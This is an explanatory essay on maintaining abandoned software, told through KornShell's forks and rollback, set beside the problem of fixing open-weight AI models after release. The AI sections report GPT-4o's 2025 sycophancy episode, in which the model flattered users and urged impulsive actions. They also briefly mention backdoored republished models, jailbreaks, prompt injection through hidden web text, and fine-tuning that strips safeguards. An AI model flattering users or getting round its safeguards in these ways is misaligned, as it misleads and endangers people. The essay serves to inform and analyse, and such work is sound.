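# Maintaining abandoned software and released AI models: KornShell's forks and safety fixes for open-weight models

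## What a fix needs in order to reach a copy already in use

Software maintenance is the work of correcting and updating a program after its release. The program's owner usually does this work or pays for it, but some owners stop, and installed copies keep running with their existing faults. Other programmers may fix those faults, but a fix made on one computer needs several more steps to reach the copies on other computers. AI models that anyone can download have the same problem, because downloaded copies can stay in use after the developer replaces or withdraws the model.

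### Programs, models and where people get them

Programmers write a program as source code, text that people can read and edit. A compiler turns that text into a file that a computer can run, and most users have only that file. A project's upstream is the place where it officially publishes its program. Many users never visit it and instead get the program through a distribution, an operating system such as Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux whose packagers take programs from upstream and send updates to the machines that run the system. A distribution may stay on an old version of a program for years. Its packagers then take a fix written for a newer version and rework it for the old one. Programmers call the reworked fix a backport.

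Where the licence permits, anyone may also maintain a separate copy of the source code, called a fork. KornShell, a program for typing commands to Unix computers, survives through forks that others developed after its owner abandoned it.

An AI language model comes with some code too, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access that developers give to their models. Some developers let nobody outside use a model. Others keep the weights on computers they control and offer a hosted model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model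 lets anyone download the weights and run them elsewhere. Most such developers withhold the training code and data, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for what they release. This matters for repair because an outsider who has only the weights can alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

People usually alter an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The result is a derivative, a new model with its own weights. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss to sort messages according to a written safety policy, and released the derivative as gpt-oss-safeguard (2025). People also make derivatives by merging two models, or by quantising one, which stores its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. Most of these models are shared through model hubs, sites where people publish and download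 weights. The largest is Hugging Face, which OpenAI recommends to its users as "a community hub" for getting gpt-oss. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), public hubs hold millions of models, and a substantial share of them descend from a comparatively small number of base releases. A fault in one base model can therefore appear in many of its derivatives.

### Six steps from a fault to a corrected copy

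A fix has to get through all of the following:

1. Someone finds the fault.
2. Someone able to repair it does so.
3. The repair appears in a place that users trust.
4. The people who run copies, the operators, learn of it.
5. The repair fits the copy they run.
6. They install the repair and keep it.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, doubt that releasing a model openly helps expose its faults the way publishing a program's code should, by letting more people look. Some bugs in open code have escaped reviewers for years, even though code is readable. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so testers mostly put questions to it and study the answers. There are also too many derivatives to test. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that hubs can struggle to find even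 the models that break the hubs' own content rules.

An official fix can be incomplete. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of how to fix security flaws, traced official fixes for flaws that had a CVE, the public identifier that users and scanning tools rely on to learn which versions a flaw affects. Some of these fixes left a gap in upstream's own code, and some of the gaps were still open in August 2026, though the study notes that attackers can't always reach an open gap. It also found that fixing the code and publishing the fix are separate events. In antisamy, a library that removes dangerous markup from web content, a gap was closed only 13 days after the change that left it, but the project still shipped two releases with the gap.

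Trust is a particular problem for people who repair something they do not own. With a program, a suspicious user can read the change or rely on others who have read it, and can sometimes rebuild the program and compare the result bit by bit with the published file. With a model, there is little to read. Zingg and colleagues describe an attacker who plants harmful behaviour in a well-known model and republishes it under the original name on a site that looks genuine. Users can guard against this by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, with the one the developer published. But this check can confirm only exact copies of the original, so a user who downloads a volunteer's improved version has to take the volunteer's word for what changed.

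Operators of ordinary software seldom have to look for fixes, because app stores, package managers and automatic updaters notify them and often install the fixes too. Zingg and colleagues find no established equivalent for models. A model can run on a machine with no internet connection, and its operator may never learn that a better version exists.

Even an operator who hears of the new version may be unable to use it. A company that fine-tuned the old weights on its own documents would lose that training if it switched to the new ones, so it would have to fine-tune and test again. *MAIAM* describes a general drift between the model that someone evaluated and the models that people run, which widens with each generation of derivatives. Software has a milder form of this problem, which is why developers backport fixes to older versions, but a programmer can usually tell from the code whether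 a patch fits.

The operator must also install the fix and keep it in place. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that updates to open weights work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, and that nothing guarantees they will. This admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops AI models. Keeping a fix in place is harder for models than for programs. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. An operator could therefore install a corrected model, fine-tune it for the company's needs, and undo the correction without noticing.

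### Why weights are harder to repair than code

Suppose a program crashes whenever someone types a very long name. A programmer finds the line that copies the name, adds a check on its length, compiles the program again and runs its tests. The rest of the source code stays the same. Zingg and colleagues observe that most security patches are like this, only a few lines long.

When a model gives dangerous medical advice, the behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so there is no single faulty line to correct. The same weights also produce the model's good answers. Developers therefore usually change the behaviour with more training. In reinforcement learning, one common method, the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This shift can also change answers that nobody meant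 to alter.

In April 2025 this happened to GPT-4o, then a main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combined several changes in one update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's pre-launch tests had mostly looked good, but none tested for flattery. The company launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

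Researchers have looked for more precise tools. One approach edits chosen weights to change a single belief. Casper and colleagues write that such an edit often fails to carry over to related questions, can interfere with other changes to the model, and has ripple effects on other beliefs. Another approach, unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after training. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to obscure the knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. A third idea is to leave the weights unchanged and send users a small file of trained numbers to place before the model's input.

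Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch guarantees that a fault is gone. That is a high standard, and the partly closed gaps in *P2Patch* suggest that software fixes often miss it too. An imperfect fix may still be worth having for an operator who wants it and doesn't intend to attack it. But the evidence favours early intervention over late repair. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, which found that removing harmful material from the training data was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards. This method can't repair a copy already in use, because it produces a different model that the operator has to be willing to switch to.

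### One company, two kinds of release

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference that hosting makes with two OpenAI models. The first is GPT-4o, after an update that made it flatter users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday, having seen the problem, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to know about the fault, or download or install anything, to get the fix.

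OpenAI did not need to know how to repair the model, because it had an earlier version that behaved better and it controlled the computers that ran ChatGPT's copies.

The second model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face was recording more than 3 million downloads of it a month. That figure overstates the number of operators, since one operator may download the model many times, but it gives an idea of how widely the copies have spread. OpenAI could not have recalled them, as its staff had acknowledged before the release. In July 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the model for more safety tests and wrote, in a post that Gizmodo reproduced, that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan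 Clark, who led the research, as saying "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get round their refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

The two cases show a difference in how much control OpenAI had after release, but Casper and colleagues name no fault in gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI tried to remove from copies already in use. OpenAI had moved much of its safety work to the time before release. It fine-tuned the model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and found that the model still stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Such tests can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, which became plain within days of ordinary use. In an open-weight release,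 people would discover a fault like that after the copies had gone out.

Withdrawing an open-weight model can still help. The UK AI Security Institute points out that halting downloads slows the spread of a harmful model, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from the hubs as a significant barrier for casual misusers, though not for determined ones. Some people also use open-weight models without keeping a private copy. OpenAI arranged for cloud companies such as Microsoft's Azure and Together AI to offer gpt-oss on their own machines. A few large operators like these, rather than the developer, control such copies, and one that swaps in a corrected version changes the model for all the customers it serves that way.

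### Three kinds of user

Whether a published fix helps depends largely on who is running the copy. Some users want the fix, but they need to hear about it and get a version that works with what they have built. Others would install it if they knew about it, but they never find out. Automatic updates exist largely for these users, and downloaded models have nothing comparable. A third group knows about the fix and does not want it.

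With most software the third kind is rare, because a security flaw usually endangers whoever runs the program. Zingg and colleagues argue that this self-interest is missing for some faults in models. Their example is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model answers what it should refuse. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to learn how to make a biological weapon is not its victim and has good reason to keep the faulty version. The public remains at risk from that person even if a thousand careful operators install the fix. Other faults do harm the operator. If hidden text on a web page can trick a company's shopping assistant into buying the wrong product, for example, the company loses money and will want the fix.

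Some users don't want a safety fix because they see it as a defect. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

Others refuse for innocent reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some paying subscribers objected that they needed more time and liked the older model's warmth. OpenAI restored it. In January 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and acknowledged that this would frustrate some users (OpenAI, 2026). Business customers kept it in their customised assistants until 3 April. Had GPT-4o been an open-weight model, users could have kept running it for as long as they had the hardware. Zingg and colleagues count this independence among the real benefits of open weights.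 Users have it because they hold their own copies, which is also why a developer cannot force a fix on a jailbreaker.

A better notice, a trusted hub or a patch that fits every derivative can help users who are willing to install a fix, but no kind of publication will get it installed by users who do not want it. The number of operators who install the fix is therefore a fair measure of success when the fault harms the operators themselves. It is a poor measure when the fault harms other people, because the copies that matter most belong to operators who will never install the fix.

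## KornShell, 2012 to 2020: departure, takeover and rollback

Users may also reject a fix because of other changes that come with it. Between 2017 and 2020, two programmers fixed many bugs in KornShell and published the result at the program's official address. Some of KornShell's keenest users wanted bugs fixed but objected to the other changes in the new version. They appealed to AT&T, which owned the address, and in February 2020 AT&T restored a version from 2012.

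### Why old scripts make a shell hard to change

A shell is the program that reads the commands a person types at a Unix computer and carries them out. David Korn wrote KornShell at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, and introduced it in 1983. In a later talk, *Ksh and the AST Toolkit*, he described the shell as both an interactive command language and a programming language. People use it as a programming language when they save commands in a file, called a script, and have the computer run the file.

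A script can stay in use long after its author has moved on. It may rely on undocumented behaviour in the version of the shell its author tested it on. If a new version treats one command differently, the script may stop halfway or do the wrong thing without warning. The shell's developers can't check for this in advance, because most scripts are on private machines.

The damage can go well beyond one script. In April 2020, Elkner told the makers of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution, that its upgrade had replaced ksh93, the established KornShell, with the newer ksh2020 (Elkner, 2020, *focal do-release-upgrade broken*). The upgraded machines could no longer start because the scripts that set up links to their storage devices needed ksh93.

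### The last stable release and the unfinished one

AT&T's developers published their last stable version, ksh93u+, on 1 August 2012. Apple (2012) distributes their change log with its own copy of the code. Nearly every entry from that summer records one small repair. On the day of the release, for example, they fixed a bug that made `cd .foo` open the directory `foo`.

KornShell's authors then left AT&T. Accounts date their departure to 2012 or 2013, and the later year has better support. *Squeezing Water from Stone* (Vashisht, 2019), a conference talk by one of the two programmers who later took over KornShell, dates the layoffs of Korn and others to 2013. A critic of the takeover who posts as jelmd, and who disagreed with Vashisht about much else, says Korn and a colleague, Glenn Fowler, stopped working there in October 2013. The critic's account appears in issue 1464 of AT&T's online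 code repository, *segfault with extended globs* (jghub, 2020), a public thread opened to report a crash.

The authors kept contributing for a while after they left, which led to the release of ksh93v- in December 2014. The minus sign marks it as a beta, a trial version its authors did not yet consider finished. According to jelmd, many people mistook it for a stable release. AT&T's *AST*, the repository's current introduction, describes 93v- as less stable than 93u+.

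AT&T's download site went offline at the end of 2015. In January 2016 an employee copied the code to GitHub, a site for sharing and collaborating on code, but jelmd reports that nobody at the company had time to look after it. The company's KornShell mailing lists also stopped working. ksh2020's *KSH93*, an introduction by the later maintainers, dates the last known message to March 2018. The lists kept sending monthly reminders to subscribers, who could not unsubscribe.

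### How two outsiders came to run the official repository

On GitHub, people with commit access can change the official code directly. Everyone else can propose changes, called pull requests, which someone with access accepts or refuses. According to jelmd, a volunteer named Danny Weldon wrote to the AT&T employee with questions, received commit access, and began sorting the bug reports around March 2017. Siteshwar Vashisht, an engineer at Red Hat, was planning a fork at the time. Weldon suggested that AT&T give Vashisht access to the official repository instead, and AT&T agreed.

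Kurtis Rader, the second programmer, had been commenting in the repository. Vashisht liked Rader's ideas and, as he later confirmed, arranged access for him. Rader received it around November 2017.

Nobody had formally chosen the two as KornShell's maintainers. Vashisht replied that no one else had been available to choose. He had tried several times to reach Korn and had received only a couple of private thank-you notes for patches. The same critic, jelmd, recalled a private message from 2017 in which Korn expressed interest in returning when he had time. Both accounts may be accurate, and in either case the program had no active author. In *Squeezing Water from Stone*, a short version of his talk for the 2019 FOSDEM conference, Vashisht was still calling for developers "who like to work on crazy problems".

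Weldon's suggestion mattered because distributions would have had to decide whether to switch to a fork. Vashisht and Rader instead worked in AT&T's repository, so their version appeared to be the next release of the program that distributions already shipped.

### What ksh2020 changed

Vashisht and Rader started from 93v-, the unfinished beta, rather than from 93u+. Vashisht began by adding patches Red Hat had been keeping for its own customers. In November 2017 they narrowed the project to KornShell and the code it needs, and stopped active work on the rest of AT&T's toolkit, which had about 200 Unix commands according to Korn's talk. By May 2019 they had a trial version, and Vashisht (2019) asked for constructive feedback on it in *ksh-2020.0.0-alpha1 is now available*. On 10 October Vashisht (2019) announced ksh-2020.0.0 as the first stable release in more than six years.

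Almost everyone wanted a new build system, the set of tools that compiles the source code into a working program. AT&T's developers had used their own tools, which packagers found awkward. Vashisht replaced them with Meson, which is widely used. Some critics would have preferred other tools, but jghub, who became the project's most persistent critic, thought the choice hardly mattered as long as the program built.

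The two programmers also replaced KornShell's own memory allocator, the part of a program that reserves and releases memory as it runs, with the operating system's. This let them run standard tools that detect memory errors. They fixed every bug that one such tool found, apart from a few memory leaks. The number of likely mistakes found by Coverity, a tool that scans source code, fell from more than two per thousand lines to almost none. They also wrote hundreds of new tests. The old test script had been so unreliable that running it could delete the user's home directory.

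Martijn Dekker, who later started a competing version, acknowledged in *ksh 93u+m* (Dekker, 2020) that ksh2020 fixed a lot of bugs, though many critical ones remained. Coverity's figures could not show whether users would be better off, because the tool looks for mistakes in the code, not for working commands that behave differently from their 2012 versions.

Vashisht and Rader also removed commands that 93v- had added. They disabled its support for JSON, a common data format, because that code had serious bugs. They dropped support for EBCDIC, a text encoding used on IBM mainframes, and for some unusual operating systems. A formatting tool put the whole source code into one consistent style, which made it easier to read but made backports to 93u+ harder, since a line-by-line comparison of the two versions now showed differences almost everywhere.

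The new version number made ksh2020 look like a direct successor. Under the old scheme it would have been ksh93w+. Scripts can read the shell's version as a number, and a script that compared ksh2020's 20200000 with 93u+'s 20120801 would treat ksh2020 as a newer ksh93.

It did not always behave like one. The most contested example was Rader's change to `cd`, the command that moves between directories. Users reported in issue 1445 that the change broke existing scripts. Vashisht agreed with them and noted that it had stayed in place even after packagers asked for its removal.

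Other faults came from the beta. On 21 December 2019 Dekker, writing as McDutchie (2019), reported in *EXIT traps don't work in forked subshells* that ksh2020 ignored exit traps in subshells that had become separate processes. An exit trap is a command that a script sets to run when it finishes, often to delete temporary files. A subshell is a separate environment inside the main shell where part of a script may run. Dekker maintained modernish, a library of functions for script writers. He saw no way round the bug, so in January 2020 he made modernish refuse to start on ksh2020.

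Rader replied that 93v- had the same fault, so he and Vashisht had not introduced it. This time jghub agreed with him. Rader blamed an old AT&T optimisation that avoided creating new processes where possible. He wanted to remove it because too few people cared about it to make it reliable. He also found the fault in one distribution's build of 93u+ but not in others, which shows how hard it was to tell which versions had a given bug. But for users moving from a working copy of 93u+, the script broke when they switched to ksh2020, regardless of who had written the faulty code.

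### The performance complaint

The slowdown was a newer problem. On 22 November 2019, jghub opened issue 1449 on AT&T's issue list, titled "serious performance breakdown of ksh2020 in comparison to ksh93u+". A month later he said ksh2020 was slower than either 93u+ or 93v- by a factor of two to three. In February 2020 he gave a more cautious estimate of up to somewhat more than a factor of two, and mentioned 30% for a mixed workload. If he was right about 93v-, Vashisht and Rader had caused the slowdown.

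These numbers come from one user who wanted ksh2020 gone, but Vashisht did not dispute the slowdown and said he would try to restore the program's speed. Debian's packagers also warned users of "a major slowdown" in a January 2020 notice (Weeraman and Glaser, 2020). *v2020 is unmaintIaned and unsupported* (Hoare, 2020), a complaint to another distribution that October, refers to issue 1449, so it adds no separate measurement.

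Nobody in the later dispute had established how much of the slowdown came from the new memory allocator, an obvious possible cause. The two sides also disagreed about how much speed mattered. Vashisht would accept some loss of speed to make the code easier to maintain, but jghub considered speed KornShell's main advantage over other shells such as Bash and saw no reason why maintainable code had to be slow. He added that the maintainers had not noticed the slowdown until he reported it. Their hundreds of new tests had evidently not revealed it.

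### A crash report

On 31 January 2020 jghub opened issue 1464 with a few lines of script that crashed ksh2020 every time. The script checked whether a long string consisted only of repeats of a given piece of text. To check this, KornShell's matching code called itself repeatedly, and each unfinished call used some of the stack, a limited area of memory. Rader traced the crash and found more than 27,000 unfinished calls when the stack ran out.

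According to jghub, the older versions 93u+ and 93v- also had this crash, so the report that led to the rollback described a bug that the rollback would not fix.

Rader asked for an analysis or a fix to go with the report, and suggested that a shell was the wrong tool for such a job. He then closed the issue and labelled it "notabug". He argued that AT&T's team had chosen this matching method long ago, and that replacing it would put backward compatibility at great risk. jghub replied that a reproducible crash is a bug, whoever designed the code, and that if nobody could fix it safely, the manual should at least list it and recommend another kind of pattern, the regular expression, which handled the same test without crashing. That would have given users a workaround without risk to old scripts. Rader's caution was reasonable for this code, but it was hard for users to accept from a maintainer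 who had changed `cd` over their objections.

In the same thread, jghub suggested a way to check whether ksh2020 had improved the program. Each bug would get three digits, for 93u+, 93v- and ksh2020 in that order, with a 1 for each version that had the bug. The crash was 111. A bug that ksh2020 had fixed would be 110 or 010, one it had inherited from the 93v- beta would be 011, and one it had introduced would be 001. He suspected that the 011 group was the largest, which would have meant that starting from 93v- was the main mistake. No one in the thread counted the bugs. A simple count would have been worth doing, although it would have treated a rare crash and a change to `cd` as equally serious.

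### The quarrel over the official name

On 2 February jghub asked Vashisht to reopen the issue and then appealed to AT&T to intervene. Within a day the thread became an argument about who could decide what KornShell was. KornShell's licence permitted forks, so nobody needed AT&T's permission to keep working on it. The two sides were arguing over AT&T's repository and the plain name "ksh", which packagers relied on to know which version to ship.

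The critics cared most about compatibility with scripts written for ksh93, and they objected that Rader had changed behaviour without first discussing it with users. They thought he should develop his ideas in a fork under another name and offer individual changes to the official project as pull requests. The critic jelmd added that neither maintainer had a mandate from the program's users. Another follower argued that outsiders would assume the company or the users had approved changes in a repository with AT&T's name on it, when neither had.

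According to jghub, ksh2020 had displaced 93u+ under the name "ksh" in FreeBSD, Debian and a collection of packages for macOS. Debian's notice supports the claim about Debian. Its packagers had treated ksh2020 as the current version of the original KornShell, and by January 2020 they were again offering 93u+, as a separate package alongside ksh2020.

The critics also had a plan, which jghub set out. Maintainers would first return to 93u+ and give it a modern build system without changing the rest of the code. They would then fix known bugs one at a time, using ksh2020 as one source of fixes.

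In his defence, Vashisht cited the labour involved. He said some of Red Hat's best engineers had told him they did not understand the code, and no one had been willing to work on it. He and Rader had collected patches from several vendors, written tests, and fixed bugs that others had left alone for years. He added that most of the people complaining had never contributed any code, and that other vendors had told him they regretted using KornShell and wanted to be rid of it.

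jghub replied that a bug report is just as accurate when its author can't write the fix. That is true, but it doesn't settle who would do the work. Kamil Dudka, also of Red Hat, thought the critics were underestimating that work. Most users send reports without patches, and somebody then has to find the cause, write a fix and check it. He estimated that 93u+ needed at least one full-time employee.

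The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the thread suggested. Vashisht wanted to ship the new version in Red Hat Enterprise Linux, so it had to behave as much like 93u+ as possible. He promised to undo changes that broke old scripts, and agreed that Rader should make any further changes of that kind in a separate fork. If the project continued on its current path, he wrote, it would produce something "that old users don't want and new users don't need". He also offered to give up his own access if users preferred other maintainers. But as long as he remained the maintainer, he would not restart from 93u+ or bring back the old memory allocator. The critics distrusted everything built on 93v-, so undoing individual changes could not satisfy them.

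### AT&T's decision

Gordon Woodhull, an AT&T employee with administrative control of the repository, joined the thread on 3 February. He had no stake in KornShell and did not intend to maintain it. He thought the trouble had started when the authors left, against their will and without successors, and several people with different goals then gained commit access with no rules for settling disagreements.

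Woodhull first asked for suggestions, then announced later the same day that the authentic AT&T version would be 93u+. AT&T would develop it no further, because nobody inside the company could maintain it. The ksh2020 work would stay available on a branch, a separate line of versions within the same repository, and anyone could continue either version in a fork elsewhere.

Vashisht answered that this "would be the death of ksh" and that a new fork would have to start from nothing to build the visibility the project had gained over the previous few years. Woodhull disagreed, writing that there was nothing special about AT&T's name and that the "code is what matters". He had helped fork another project after its owner, Square, stopped maintaining it, and that fork had flourished.

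The history of ksh2020 suggests that Woodhull underrated the importance of the repository's address. Distributions adopted ksh2020 before many of its problems became clear, probably in part because it was in AT&T's repository. KornShell also got less help than the fork in Woodhull's own example, which Square had linked to from its old repository. In its current introduction, AT&T only tells readers to search the web for an actively maintained version, although Woodhull had offered to list the forks there.

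Dudka's position is harder to dismiss as partisan because he worked at the same company as Vashisht. He doubted that distributions cared much which repository they downloaded from. Red Hat needed old scripts to keep working, and he thought Rader's approach fit poorly with that. Red Hat also needed code it could build and repair, which would be difficult if the critics insisted on supporting obsolete machines. He proposed returning the main line to 93u+ and keeping ksh2020 on a side branch to preserve the record of its bugs and fixes. AT&T's solution was similar.

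Woodhull's ruling settled what AT&T would call its own version but did not provide a maintainer for KornShell. Vashisht had asked who would take over as lead and called for written goals and a policy for resolving conflicts, but nobody had volunteered to lead. He wished the critics luck and said he would ask AT&T to remove his access.

### Dating the rollback

On 4 February Woodhull moved the discussion to issue 1466 and made a concrete proposal there, which AT&T carried out within days. The DragonFly BSD project hosts a copy of the ksh2020 branch with files dated 8 February. In a notice at the top of that branch, *This branch is not supported* (2020), AT&T names Vashisht and Rader as the main authors, says it has no part in maintaining their version, and states that it officially hosts only 93u+ and the experimental 93v-.

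FreeBSD's list of changes confirms the timing. In an entry dated 9 February 2020, *att/ast on Github has branched ksh2020 and reverted mainline back to*, FreeBSD's packager Cy Schubert (writing as cy) recorded that AT&T had moved ksh2020 to a branch and restored the older code, and cited issues 1464 and 1466 for the reasons. The March 2020 date sometimes given for the rollback is therefore too late.

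On 22 February Schubert changed FreeBSD's package to match. The accompanying note, *AT&T AST (att/ast) on github has rewound their repo back to ksh93u+*, explains that AT&T chose 93u+ because 93v- was an abandoned, unstable and unfinished beta.

The rollback changed the code packagers would find in AT&T's repository, but it didn't affect copies of ksh2020 that were already installed or immediately stop new installations. The Ubuntu upgrade that left machines unable to start was still installing ksh2020 in April, and Debian's main package didn't return to the older version until late June.

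AT&T kept a record of the abandoned work, including its *archived wiki for ksh2020 branch of att/ast*. The ksh2020 code also moved to a separate repository, but nobody developed it further there, and the owner closed the repository to changes in October 2021. Vashisht's fear came true for ksh2020, though losing the official address may not have been the only cause, since he had also stepped back from the project. By June 2020 Dekker had restarted KornShell development from 93u+ under the name 93u+m, and he was using ksh2020's bug records to work out which fixes to carry back.

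## KornShell since 2020: the restart and the route of fixes to installed shells

Critics of ksh2020 made the first attempt to restart KornShell's development. In February 2020, soon after AT&T restored the 2012 code, jelmd, jghub and others set up a fork called ksh-community. They copied 93u+ into a new repository, removed AT&T's other Unix tools, and documented how to reproduce those steps. They then did almost nothing for four months. In the mailing-list thread where Dekker announced his own version that June, jghub, signing as Joerg van den Hoff, blamed outside circumstances. He said he knew KornShell's command language better than C, the language of its source code, and the colleagues who could have done the C work had no time.

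In May 2020 Dekker stopped waiting and began fixing 93u+ himself. On 9 June he announced the result, ksh 93u+m, under the heading "KornShell reboot, take 3". He hoped the fork would be temporary, and he invited ksh-community to take all his fixes if the group ever got started.

### Dekker's rules and his sources of fixes

Dekker published six rules with the announcement, most of them in response to complaints about ksh2020. The project would fix bugs and add no features. Contributors would not do major rewrites or restructure code they did not fully understand. Documented behaviour would stay the same unless POSIX, the standard for Unix shells, required a change. Contributors would explain each fix in the record of changes, with no other formalities. Dekker did not promise to preserve bugs, so a script that relied on broken, undocumented behaviour could still stop working.

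He later tightened the rule on POSIX. According to the project's current introduction, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, changes made to comply with the standard apply only in a separate POSIX mode, so that old scripts keep working.

Dekker knew many of KornShell's bugs from working around them in modernish, his library for script writers, and he had sent patches to the authors of most other shells. He admitted that he did not understand most of KornShell's barely commented code. He would leave those parts alone, but accept patches from people who could convince him that they understood the code they were changing. Dudka, the Red Hat engineer who had argued for returning to 93u+, preferred this policy to ksh-community's.

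Dekker took many of his repairs from ksh2020, much as jghub had proposed in February. His project, 93u+m, later reviewed the patches that OpenSUSE, Red Hat and Solaris had added to their copies of 93u+. For years, one vendor's customers might have had a fix that another's lacked. 93u+m gave packagers a single place to find these fixes and a place to send new ones.

### Checking the starting point

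Dekker had started from ksh-community's copy of 93u+ to avoid having to remove AT&T's other tools. The day after the announcement, Vashisht wrote that he did not trust that copy. ksh-community had added thousands of lines in a single commit, or recorded change, and he asked whether Dekker had checked that nobody had tampered with the files.

Dekker thought the question was fair and answered it the same day with a few commands, which he posted so that others could repeat them. He used Git, the system that records the project's changes, to list every difference between AT&T's code as ksh-community had found it on 14 February and the first commit of 93u+m. The list was 43 megabytes because it included all the deleted tools. Dekker searched it for changed or added files and found eight. Five were documentation, one was a list of files for Git to ignore, one was a script with a corrected copyright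 year, and one was a source file that a tool had regenerated without substantial differences.

This was good evidence that ksh-community had not altered the shell. It could not show that AT&T's repository matched what Korn's team had released in 2012, but Vashisht trusted that repository and had recommended it. Dekker's search also skipped deleted files, which made sense when looking for tampering, but he had already found that two of the deletions did harm. ksh-community had removed nmake, which regenerates the build instructions, and pty, which lets a test imitate a person typing. Without pty, the project could not run its only automatic tests of the shell's interactive use.

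Vashisht found no fault with the result but said he would avoid any code that ksh-community's members had worked on. His opinion mattered because he was the main packager of KornShell for Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a role Dudka confirmed in the thread.

Dekker at first refused to start over from AT&T's repository because it would mean redoing too much work and would inconvenience a developer who was already sending him several changes a day. On 11 June he changed his mind. Neither Dudka nor jghub saw a need for the move, but Dekker wanted Vashisht's support and the missing tools, and he was tired of the quarrel between the two camps. He chose AT&T's repository because it was "now properly disassociated from both sides".

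Dekker then carried out the rebuild. Ecosyste.ms lists the present repository as a fork of AT&T's, created at 14:18 UTC on 11 June 2020, a little over an hour after he announced his decision. The commits also confirm the rebuild. *Patch vulnerability CVE-2019-14868* (Dekker, 2020), a fix dated 21 May, includes a line showing that he copied it from an earlier commit, as he would have done when moving his work to the new repository.

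Two days later jelmd told Dekker that he had panicked over nothing, and showed how to install the missing tools separately with a few commands. If jelmd was right, the rebuild gained Dekker little besides goodwill, but the goodwill was useful. Vashisht later gave the project his GitHub account named "ksh93", so people looking for KornShell now find 93u+m at an address that looks official.

### Releases from 2021 to 2026

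Dekker (2021), in *[ANN] ksh 93u+m 1.0.0-beta.1*, announced the first beta on 10 May 2021. Version 1.0.0 followed on 1 August 2022, exactly ten years after 93u+. Dekker (2022), in *[ANN] KornShell 93u+m/1.0.0*, gave the developers' estimate that it fixed roughly a thousand bugs compared with an unpatched copy of 93u+. Users whose distributions had been patching their copies would have gained less.

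The release also went somewhat beyond the rules by adding some new features, which Dekker said the developers had needed to repair serious design flaws or complete what AT&T's team had left unfinished. A few changes could affect old scripts. The pattern `.*`, which people use to select hidden files, also selected the current directory and the one above it in 93u+, but selects only the hidden files in 1.0.0. In ordinary KornShell arithmetic, `010` now always means ten, where 93u+ sometimes treated it as eight. The release differed from ksh2020 partly because its developers took more care, keeping such changes to a minimum and publishing a list of them for users to check.

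Version 1.0.10 came out in August 2024. According to FreeBSD's *shells/ksh*, it fixed a serious, longstanding bug that made integer division by a negative number fail with a false "divide by zero" error on ARM and other non-Intel processors. It also fixed a fault, introduced by an earlier change, that could make a script abort. In its announcement, *[ANN] ksh 93u+m/1.0.10*, the project still described its aim as fixing a shell that AT&T had left "buggy and unreliable".

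That was still the latest numbered release in the summer of 2026. Development had slowed but continued. On 28 April 2026 FreeBSD's packager, cy (2026), updated its development package, *shells/ksh-devel*, to the newest code in the repository. In November Debian was offering 1.0.10 with eight patches of its own. A fix made since August 2024 therefore reaches people who build the newest code or install a development package. Others get it only if their distribution's packagers copy it into the older release.

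### How Debian sent out older code as an update

Debian's updater normally replaces an installed package only if the available one has a higher version number.

That rule made it hard to undo the switch to ksh2020. Debian's package versions began with `93u+20120801` for the 2012 shell and `2020.0.0` for ksh2020. Since 2020 is greater than 93, the updater treated ksh2020 as an upgrade. If the packagers had published the 2012 code again under its old number, the updater would have left ksh2020 in place.

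On 27 June 2020 Anuradha Weeraman, one of the packagers, worked around this by publishing the 2012 code under the version number `2020.0.0+really93u+20120801-6` (Debian, 2020). The updater compares versions from left to right. Both numbers began with `2020.0.0`, but the new one continued with `+really` where the old one had only Debian's revision number, so the updater treated the new one as later. The part after "really" identifies the actual code for human readers. Users of Debian's development version therefore got the 2012 shell back through their usual updates, without having to know about the dispute or ask for a downgrade.

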